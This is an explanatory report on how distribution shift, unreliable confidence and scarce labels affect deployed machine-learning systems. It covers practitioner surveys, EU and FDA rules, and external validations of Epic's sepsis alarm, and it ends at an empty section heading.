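# Distribution shift, uncertainty and scarce labels: what deployed machine-learning systems need, and the research problems behind those needs

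## What do deployed systems need that a good test score does not show?

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that identifies sick patients or fraudulent payments, developers collect past cases, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. They then test the model on cases they kept back, and if it scores well enough, a hospital or bank starts using it. Its users then depend on things the score did not measure. The model has to stay accurate on data unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. Its stated confidence has to be believable, which is the concern of uncertainty quantification. Developers also have to build and check the model with however many labelled cases they can get, often very few. Research on this problem is called label-efficient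 learning.

### The test score and its assumption

Most accuracy figures come from a simple procedure. Developers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and rank models on the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this "one simple trick". The split is needed because a model can do well on its training set by memory alone. The chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares a student who memorises old exam papers with one who has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns. The first student gets 100% if the exam reuses old questions but may be lost if the questions are new, while the second gets about 90% either way. Developers usually hold out a further portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model, so that the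 test set stays untouched until the end.

Suppose the n test cases are a random sample of the population that matters, and the model gets a share ε of that population wrong. The share of errors on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of ε, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1−ε)/n), which is at most √(0.25/n). According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on a large-sample approximation. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. These figures apply only to one model, tested once. If a team tests 20 models on the same test set and each has a 5% chance of a misleading score, one score will be misleading on average. And if the team designs its next model after looking at the last result,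 the test set is no longer a fresh sample for that model.

All of this assumes that training cases, test cases and future cases are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are drawn independently from one probability distribution, P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the outcome. Splitting one dataset at random roughly ensures that the training and test sets have the same distribution, but nothing guarantees that next year's patients will share it. Ten thousand test cases from one hospital measure how the model does at that hospital, in those years, and the margin of one percentage point does not carry over to the hospital across town. Collecting more test cases from the same source shrinks the margin but does not make the result apply to other hospitals or later years.

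Without the assumption, or some weaker one in its place, we cannot conclude anything about the new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the photographs stay the same but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A classifier would then be wrong wherever it used to be right, and nobody could tell from the new photographs alone.

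### How the data can change

Distribution shift (called "dataset shift" in older work) is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The causes are mostly ordinary. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) describes a hypothetical company that developed pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other makes. *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007), a blog account of a research workshop, gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict which applicants will make claims but has claims records only for people it agreed to insure in the past.

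Probability theory lets one write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the outcome. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may meet cartoons, which look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places, which changes how much people smoke without changing the lung-cancer risk of a person with a given habit. Storkey concludes that covariate shift does no harm if the model has P(Y|X) right everywhere, because other people's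 habits have no bearing on one person's risk. Real models are only roughly right, and mostly where the training data were dense, so the shift can make their predictions worse. A straight line through curved data, for example, can fit well in the middle and badly at the ends, where the new population may lie. A measured difference between two datasets is therefore no proof of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, makes the same point about AI systems in general, that what matters is which features changed and how robust the system is to that change.

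In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. Flu causes the same fever and cough in January as in July, but far more people have it in January. As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

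In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) itself changes. In the textbook's everyday example, the right name for the same soft drink depends on the part of the United States. Similarly, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a mental illness, the same patient can move from one diagnostic category to another.

A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that label shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu when flu is widespread. The name "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(Y|X) that a change in P(Y) cannot explain, but usage varies. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates a popular taxonomy in which concept shift requires either P(X) or P(Y) to stay the same, and "other shift" covers whatever fits none of the definitions. A real deployment may well fall into that last category. *Binary Quantification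 and Dataset Shift* ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning method, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the right answer is.

It would help to know which kind of shift a system faces, but the data is often not enough to tell. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) studies how to estimate how common each outcome is in new, unlabelled data, and notes that in its setting the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The difference matters in practice. Suppose a clinic sees twice as many coughing patients as last month. If flu has become more common (label shift), a cough is stronger evidence of flu than it was before. If more people with the same risk are coming in with coughs (covariate shift), a cough is no stronger evidence of flu than it was before.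 The records of who coughed look alike in both cases, so someone has to test the patients to find out.

### What an alarm means when fewer people are ill

Many deployed models are used to trigger an alarm. Overall accuracy describes such a system poorly, and the 2021 edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* says it is seldom the right measure once predictions are turned into decisions. Medicine uses better measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the alarm sounds, P(alarm|ill). Specificity is the share of well patients for whom it stays silent, P(no alarm|well). Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are correct, P(ill|alarm), which is what a nurse responding to the alarms sees.

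The alarm usually sounds when a score crosses a threshold that somebody chose. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random ill patient scores above a random well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* (Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan) gives the example of a weather model: if it is calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days for which the model gave an 80% chance of rain.

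Two hospitals with 10,000 patients each install the same hypothetical alarm, which has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94. The illness affects 7% of patients in one hospital and 2% in the other.

| | 7% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alarms (60% of the ill) | 420 | 120 |
| Well patients | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alarms (6% of the well) | 558 | 588 |
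| All alarms | 978 | 708 |
| PPV | 43% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 93.3% |

The same arithmetic in one line, with π for the share of patients who are ill:

PPV = 0.60π / (0.60π + 0.06(1 − π))

Both hospitals use the same model, and the only difference is label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in both because they depend on P(X|Y), which has not changed. Yet nearly half the alarms are real in the first hospital, and only about one in six in the second. Accuracy is higher in the second hospital because it has more well patients, and the alarm is usually right about those. Software that never sounded an alarm would be 98% accurate there. Calibration also suffers, since telling a doctor that a patient who triggers the alarm has a 43% chance of being ill is reasonable in the first hospital but far too high in the second.

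Whether 17% is too low depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Tran and colleagues give a medical example in which missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, responding to an alarm is worthwhile on average if more than one alarm in eleven (9%) is correct, and this system meets that threshold until the illness rate drops to about 1%. This calculation assumes that staff keep responding when five out of six alarms are false, which is doubtful.

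If the shift is pure label shift, the second hospital can work out its own illness rate without any labels. The alarm sounds for 7.08% of patients, and solving 0.60π + 0.06(1 − π) = 0.0708 gives π = 2%. Dive into Deep Learning gives a version of this method for any number of categories, using a table of how often the model mistakes each category for every other. The estimate can be wrong if the shift is not pure label shift. Suppose ill patients at the second hospital arrive earlier, with milder signs, and the sensitivity there is 0.40. The same 7.08% alarm rate then corresponds to an illness rate of about 3.2%. The hospital would still compute 2% and believe its alarm catches 60% of ill patients, when it catches only 40%. To discover this, it needs local labels, meaning true outcomes for some of its own patients.

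### Why labels are scarce

Labelling data takes expert time, and the need for it continues after a system is deployed. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) observe in *DC-Check*, a checklist for people who build machine-learning systems, that good datasets tend to be one-off efforts that take a huge amount of human labelling, while a model in use may need new data as often as daily. Even a task that seems fixed, such as finding pneumonia in an X-ray, needs its data refreshed. They say data preparation typically takes 80% of the time in a data-science project.

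Some labels cannot be bought because they do not exist yet. In Storkey's smoking example, the label is whether a patient develops lung cancer within five years, so today's patient can't be labelled for five years, and smoking habits may have changed again by then. Other labels never arrive. For example, the insurer will not learn whether the applicants it turned away would have made claims. Privacy rules and limits on access prevent developers from obtaining still more labels, and Seedat and colleagues note that this is particularly true in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

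Rare outcomes make a model as hard to check as to train. According to Dive into Deep Learning, researchers can get only a few thousand cases for many important medical problems, and for a rare disease they may be lucky to get hundreds. Suppose a hospital labels 200 of its patients. If the model is right 90% of the time, that sample measures its accuracy to within about four percentage points, but the estimate of sensitivity depends only on the patients who are ill. If 7% are ill, the sample includes about 14 of them, and an estimate of a true sensitivity of 0.60 has a margin of roughly plus or minus 26 points. If 2% are ill, there are only four, and the estimate is close to worthless. The hospital would then have to label about 5,000 patients to include 100 who are ill.

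Scarce labels can cause distribution shift, because developers who lack labelled data use whatever they can find. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients but could not easily get them from healthy men of the same age, so it asked students on a university campus to give blood. A classifier could have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A test set made from the same samples would have shown the same high accuracy, even if the classifier relied on those other differences. Seedat and colleagues recount a similar mistake from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers used a common set of chest scans as their healthy controls without realising that the scans were of children, so their models learned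 to tell adults from children.

### Names for the problems

Statisticians knew about this problem long before it had a name in machine learning. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the concept of covariate shift in 2000. In December 2006, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues ran a workshop called *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions* at the main machine-learning conference, then known as NIPS. The workshop led to their 2009 book, whose preface gives the example of an email spam filter that took a few years to develop and may no longer work because spam has changed in the meantime.

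*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems, says under the heading "Robustness to Distributional Change" that a model should often perform well on data from a different distribution than its training data, and that there should be some way to tell when it performs badly. Developers have plenty of labelled data during training but little or none once the model is in use. The agenda's example, drawn from first-hand experience, is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. It also describes a hypothetical wrong diagnosis made with such high confidence that no one flags the case for human review. Later work still uses this framing. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) surveys the links between particular causes of shift and particular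 safety problems, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* begins its treatment of the subject with the difference between training and deployment distributions.

The demands are hard to separate in practice. A hospital with no local labels cannot check the model's accuracy, so it has to rely on the model's confidence estimates, which shift also degrades. Tran and colleagues show that accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both get worse as image corruption increases. Researchers still mostly study these demands as separate problems. The table pairs each problem with the complaint that solving it would have to address. How well these pairings hold up is a separate question.

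| What the user says | What lies behind it | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| "It worked at the other site." | The data here differ from the training data | Out-of-distribution generalisation |
| "It is sure and wrong." | Stated confidence does not match how often the answers are right | Uncertainty quantification |
| "We have 200 labelled cases." | Too few local labels to train a model, or even to check one | Label-efficient learning |

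## Who asks for these properties, and what do they say?

The three complaints in the table above are paraphrases. Researchers have recorded what practitioners say in a handful of surveys and interview studies, and those responses match the first complaint ("It worked at the other site") much better than the other two. Regulators also want accuracy that lasts, but the rules described below let the maker of a system specify how accurate it should be.

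### The surveys and interviews

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviews published accounts of deployment from many industries, mostly from the preceding five years. It includes no interviews and does not try to rank the problems. Other researchers went to practitioners directly. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports what people want from tools that monitor a model in use. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveys practitioners on what goes wrong in production. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with experts on medical AI. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025)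 studies agents, systems in which a large language model uses tools such as search to work through a task of several steps.

| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Shergadwala and colleagues | 13 practitioners | Approached people who build monitoring tools or need them |
| Naveed and colleagues | 91 practitioners in 11 countries | 63 through social media, mostly by direct message; 28 through a paid survey panel |
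| Owens and colleagues | 21 experts on AI in healthcare | Personal contacts, academic websites, referrals |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams interviewed; 306 people surveyed, 86 of them with a system in production or pilot | Own professional network, referrals, events at Berkeley, social media |

None of these studies used a random sample, so the percentages describe the people who answered and may be far from the true figures for the industry. Two of the three people who wrote the 2022 interview study worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and the study recruited people who already cared about monitoring. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan and just over half had worked with machine learning for three years or less. The healthcare experts all did some academic research, and 19 of the 21 were in the United States. Pan and colleagues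 began with large technology companies they already knew and analysed only systems that had reached users, so their main results would leave out any team that gave up because its agent was too unreliable.

### Accuracy after installation

In a survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues, 70% had encountered problems with a system in production. The researchers sorted the problems into seven themes. Model performance was the largest at 38%, ahead of slow responses (25%) and infrastructure (14%). The seven figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the problems mentioned, not of the people. The performance theme includes differences between training and production data, changes in how people use the system, badly formatted data, rare cases and false statements by generative models. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how much of the 38% is due to distribution shift.

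Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 people, all of whom named both model performance and data drift as things to monitor. One company watched for drift in its model's predictions "as a proxy for model performance". Nearly all the healthcare experts interviewed by Owens and colleagues brought up drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling decisions. A computer scientist among them complained that a model could not recognise the same condition when the images came from a different scanner. A legal and policy expert described models that developers watch closely at one large academic health system and then deploy around the world, with "no idea how well they work in the southern Idaho community care center".

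Concern doesn't always lead to spending, though. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any institution their interviewees described, even though the interviewees understood the problem. They suggest that hospitals benefit from not looking for faults in their models, because the law does not always hold an institution liable for harm it never knew about. They also suggest that fear plays a part, and a clinical informaticist told them that colleagues know very well about the flaws in their models but do not want to be "left behind". Both explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on interviewees' beliefs about other people's motives.

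People who build agents talk about reliability. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners chose "core technical performance" as their top development priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The first category combines reliability with robustness and scalability, so the share for reliability alone is unknown. Pan and colleagues define reliability as "consistent correct behavior over time", which requires more than accuracy under distribution shift. An agent that answers a question correctly on Monday and gets the same question wrong on Tuesday is unreliable, even though the input is the same. Some teams also reported that prompts and tests written around the old model's behaviour stopped working when a provider upgraded the underlying model. At least one team had to keep running the old model alongside the new one. The usual definition of distribution shift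 does not cover such an upgrade, because the model has changed and the data may not have.

Teams mostly get reliability by restricting what the agent may do. Of the agents in the survey, 68% run for fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fix the sequence of tasks in advance, and some let the agent read a company's systems but not change them. People then check the output. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents rely primarily on human evaluation, but only 31 people answered that question, and they could tick several methods. About 23 of them ticked human checking. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Human checking is clearly common, but the survey answers alone do not establish that it is the main method in three out of four systems.

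Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct outputs, so they had no standard test score of the kind described in the previous section. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which a team gives different users different versions of the system and compares the results.

The researchers collected this evidence between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced these, and the limit of ten steps is probably the most outdated finding.

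### Labels

The sources disagree about how much the shortage of labels matters. Paleyes and colleagues call missing labels one of the most problematic reasons why developers have to add to their data. Sometimes there are too few experts. In medical imaging, several specialists normally label each image so that their answers can be combined, and they rarely have time to label a large dataset this way. In other fields there is too much data. A single network connection can carry up to 1.5 million packets a second, and anyone training a model to recognise attacks has to trace each sampled packet to its origin to label it. Some tools label packets automatically, but studies found error rates of almost 100% for certain applications.

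By contrast, Naveed and colleagues conclude that a lack of labelled data was not a major concern for their respondents. Only 34% of the participants, or about 31 people, answered the question about monitoring difficulties. Problems with data quality and availability, including missing true outcomes, made up 8% of the difficulties they named. The 8% is somewhat too low as a measure of the label problem, because the researchers counted the cost of labelling under a different theme, the extra work and expense of monitoring.

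The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Paleyes and colleagues described what it takes to build a model. Naveed and colleagues asked about monitoring, and their respondents already had a model to monitor. Anyone who had abandoned a project for lack of labels would have had little to say about monitoring.

Large language models have moved the shortage of labels from training to testing. Of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues, 14 used an existing model without further training and controlled it through written instructions, which takes few or no labelled examples. They still needed correct answers to test the result. Two teams, one of them automating insurance approvals for clinicians, spent months collecting and labelling data because no public data existed in their fields. The insurance team otherwise learned of its agent's mistakes only through their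 consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, only one had experts label the answers from scratch. The other four built theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

Practitioners do describe the third complaint, which a researcher would call having too few local labels. They usually say that they have no benchmark or that testing takes months.

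### Stated confidence

Demand for believable confidence estimates is the hardest to find. The seven themes in the survey by Naveed and colleagues include no complaint about them. When asked which aspects of a system they prioritize in monitoring, respondents most often chose model performance (12%), then response time (11%) and safety (9%). The other reported answers include privacy, sustainability, explainability and human values, but not calibration or uncertainty. Respondents could add an aspect of their own, and the only addition the researchers report is tracking model versions. The main dimensions of monitoring that Shergadwala and colleagues drew from their interviews do not include calibration either. No row in the long table of deployment problems compiled by Paleyes and colleagues is about uncertainty. They do mention that verification could include numerical bounds on a model's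 error, but add, citing earlier work, that this rarely happens in practice.

Some teams already depend on confidence estimates. In the study by Pan and colleagues, teams that used a second language model to judge the first one's answers had the judge attach a confidence score to each. Answers with low scores went to human experts. People also checked a random sample of the answers with high scores, which matters because the system fails if the judge is confident about wrong answers. Paleyes and colleagues cite work recommending software that detects unusual inputs, partly because badly calibrated models make overconfident predictions on data unlike their training data. In both examples, developers need to know which answers to distrust, and well-calibrated probabilities are one possible way to find out.

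Few people ask for calibration by name, probably in part because poor calibration shows up only when someone compares many predictions with what happened, whereas a wrong answer is visible to whoever receives it. A user who gets a wrong answer from a model that stated 95% confidence will probably report the error rather than the stated confidence. A probability also adds less where a person checks every output anyway, as with many of the agents above. None of the studies tested these explanations, and a survey that asked directly about confidence might well find more demand.

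### From complaint to research problem

"Drift" is the one technical term in this area that practitioners regularly use. One respondent to Naveed and colleagues complained that "setting up accurate drift detection" was difficult, and interviewees in the other studies use the word freely. The people quoted in these studies ask for a model that keeps working, or for alerts that don't wake them at midnight for no good reason. None of them asks by name for any of the three research problems (out-of-distribution generalisation, uncertainty quantification and label-efficient learning).

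The categories in these studies partly reflect what the researchers already thought was important. In the survey, the first author assigned codes to the open answers under the other authors' supervision. Shergadwala and colleagues used their own knowledge of monitoring to decide which aspect of it an interviewee was talking about. This is normal practice in qualitative research, and without it the answers could not be compared.

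Pan and colleagues identify a research opportunity that is quite different from what the teams they interviewed said. The teams gave practical reasons for not training their own models. Training takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it when a new version of the underlying model comes out. Two teams said that existing models already did what they needed. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues infer from the trouble with new versions that there are opportunities for research on "sample-efficient post-training", meaning further training that needs fewer examples. The inference is reasonable, since such methods would make retraining less work, but it is the researchers' own, and the two teams satisfied with existing models would have no use for the methods.

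Regulation can also create demand for these properties. Shergadwala and colleagues found that requests to monitor models for bias came mainly from clients who faced regulation, especially big banks. If lawmakers required calibrated probabilities, practitioners would presumably start asking for them.

### What the rules require

The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either systems for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, or AI that forms part of a product already covered by other EU safety law. As of December 2026 these requirements do not yet apply; according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.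 The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act comes closest to addressing distribution shift in its rules on data. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version of July 2026, training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. A company that trained a diagnostic model in one country and sold it in another would have to consider the difference. The article sets no minimum quantity of data and does not exempt developers who have few labels. It requires them to assess whether they have enough suitable data and to identify gaps that would prevent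 compliance. The rule will probably increase demand for labels, because testing a model on representative data requires the correct answers for those data.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article sets no figure, but the European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, and the European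 Commission's *Article 13* repeats this duty as part of what they must tell the organisations that use their systems.

How informative a declared figure is depends on the metric. For the two hospitals with the same alarm, a declared sensitivity would be correct in both, but a positive predictive value measured in the first would be badly wrong in the second. Article 15 does not prescribe either metric. Articles 10 and 15 also do not mention calibration or the confidence of individual answers, so a provider could meet their accuracy requirements with a system that does not show users which answers to doubt.

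The 2026 regulation also extends a grace period for high-risk systems. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the new rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A change in the patients or applicants whom the system assesses does not end the exemption, although it can reduce accuracy as much as a design change can. Providers of systems that do come under the rules need a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans.

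The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed rules under the EU's separate civil aviation regulation. They include accuracy and robustness, again without a numerical threshold, and "take into account" leaves the Commission some room to adapt them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has been more specific about changes to models. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans became final on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A manufacturer that expects to update its model can describe in advance the updates and how it will validate them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new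 application each time, provided it follows the plan exactly. This removes one obstacle to retraining a model whose data have shifted.

The FDA's device chief, Tarver, told MedTech Dive that developers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patient population, and should validate them in that population. The agency published draft guidance in January 2025 that also covers monitoring after sale. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the monitoring plans the FDA has in mind, in which a manufacturer explains how it will detect changes in performance and look for causes such as shifts in input data. In these accounts, the FDA names distribution shift as a problem more plainly than the AI Act does, but they mention no minimum accuracy, and the agency judges the plan that the manufacturer proposes.

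Banks have faced such demands for longer. After the global financial crisis, regulators began to examine how banks build, approve and maintain their models. Paleyes and colleagues (2022) cite guidelines from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and the European Central Bank under which a bank needs a framework for managing model risk, covering every model it uses for business decisions. By their account, the bank must show that it has tested its models extensively and understands how they behave. Paleyes and colleagues mention no required level of accuracy and no rule on stated confidence or on the number of labelled cases.

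## What has happened to models after they were installed?

The Epic Sepsis Model is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Independent researchers have since tested both versions on real patients, so the developer's figures can be compared with the model's performance in hospitals.

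### The first version

Version 1 was a logistic regression that combined facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

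They counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm, which occurred in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 12%. Doctors were already treating many of these 843 patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alarm.

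Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Two of the studies come from Michigan and overlap in time, so they are not fully independent. The third covers nine other hospitals, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

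The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs of the nine (0.54 and 0.56), while the hospital with the least, at 4%, had an AUROC of 0.72. Label shift alone can't explain this pattern because it leaves AUROC unchanged, so the features of patients with or without sepsis must also have differed between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in people who are already very sick. That is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together.

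### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan result. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the study's configuration hypothetical. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

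The complaint about the threshold is weak. A different threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63. A higher one would have cut the false alarms but missed at least as many sepsis cases, and the alarm was already missing two thirds of them. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen the same threshold, 6, for its real alerts, and that Epic itself suggested a value between 5 and 8.

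Epic has a better case on definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise but said its analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

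Epic made a similar point in 2022, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company said that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition", and that Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition it had since adopted, did not exist when it developed the first model. Epic may well have developed the model before Sepsis-3 existed, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released the model.

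Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters by scoring version 1 in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations:

| Which scores count | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Only scores from before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem called label leakage. An alarm is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and at that stage version 1 did no better than guessing. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since the model also has less data early in a stay.

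The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's 0.63 is a poor measure of distribution shift, because Epic and Michigan not only had different patients but also defined sepsis and its onset differently. Kamran and colleagues found a larger difference within a single hospital.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. It used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis as its outcome and let hospitals tune the model on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model before switching it on, and the study period at each began right afterward. To compare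 the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
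| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic reports figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and the model scored higher than that at two of the four sites. Epic and the outside researchers both used the Sepsis-3 definition for version 2, and the large gap between their version 1 results did not recur.

The row of thresholds matters most to a hospital about to install the model. If each site set its alarm at its threshold in the table, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger the alarm only in Michigan. The same score meant a different risk at each site, even after tuning, so a hospital that copied a neighbouring hospital's threshold could get far more alarms than it expected or miss far more patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A nurse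 could easily mistake a score between 0 and 100 for a percentage risk.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. At every site, about three quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Repeated scoring of each patient adds to the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues estimate that if every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total, but each remaining alert would still probably be false.

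The 60% is also a favorable figure because it excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there.

### Why version 2 did better

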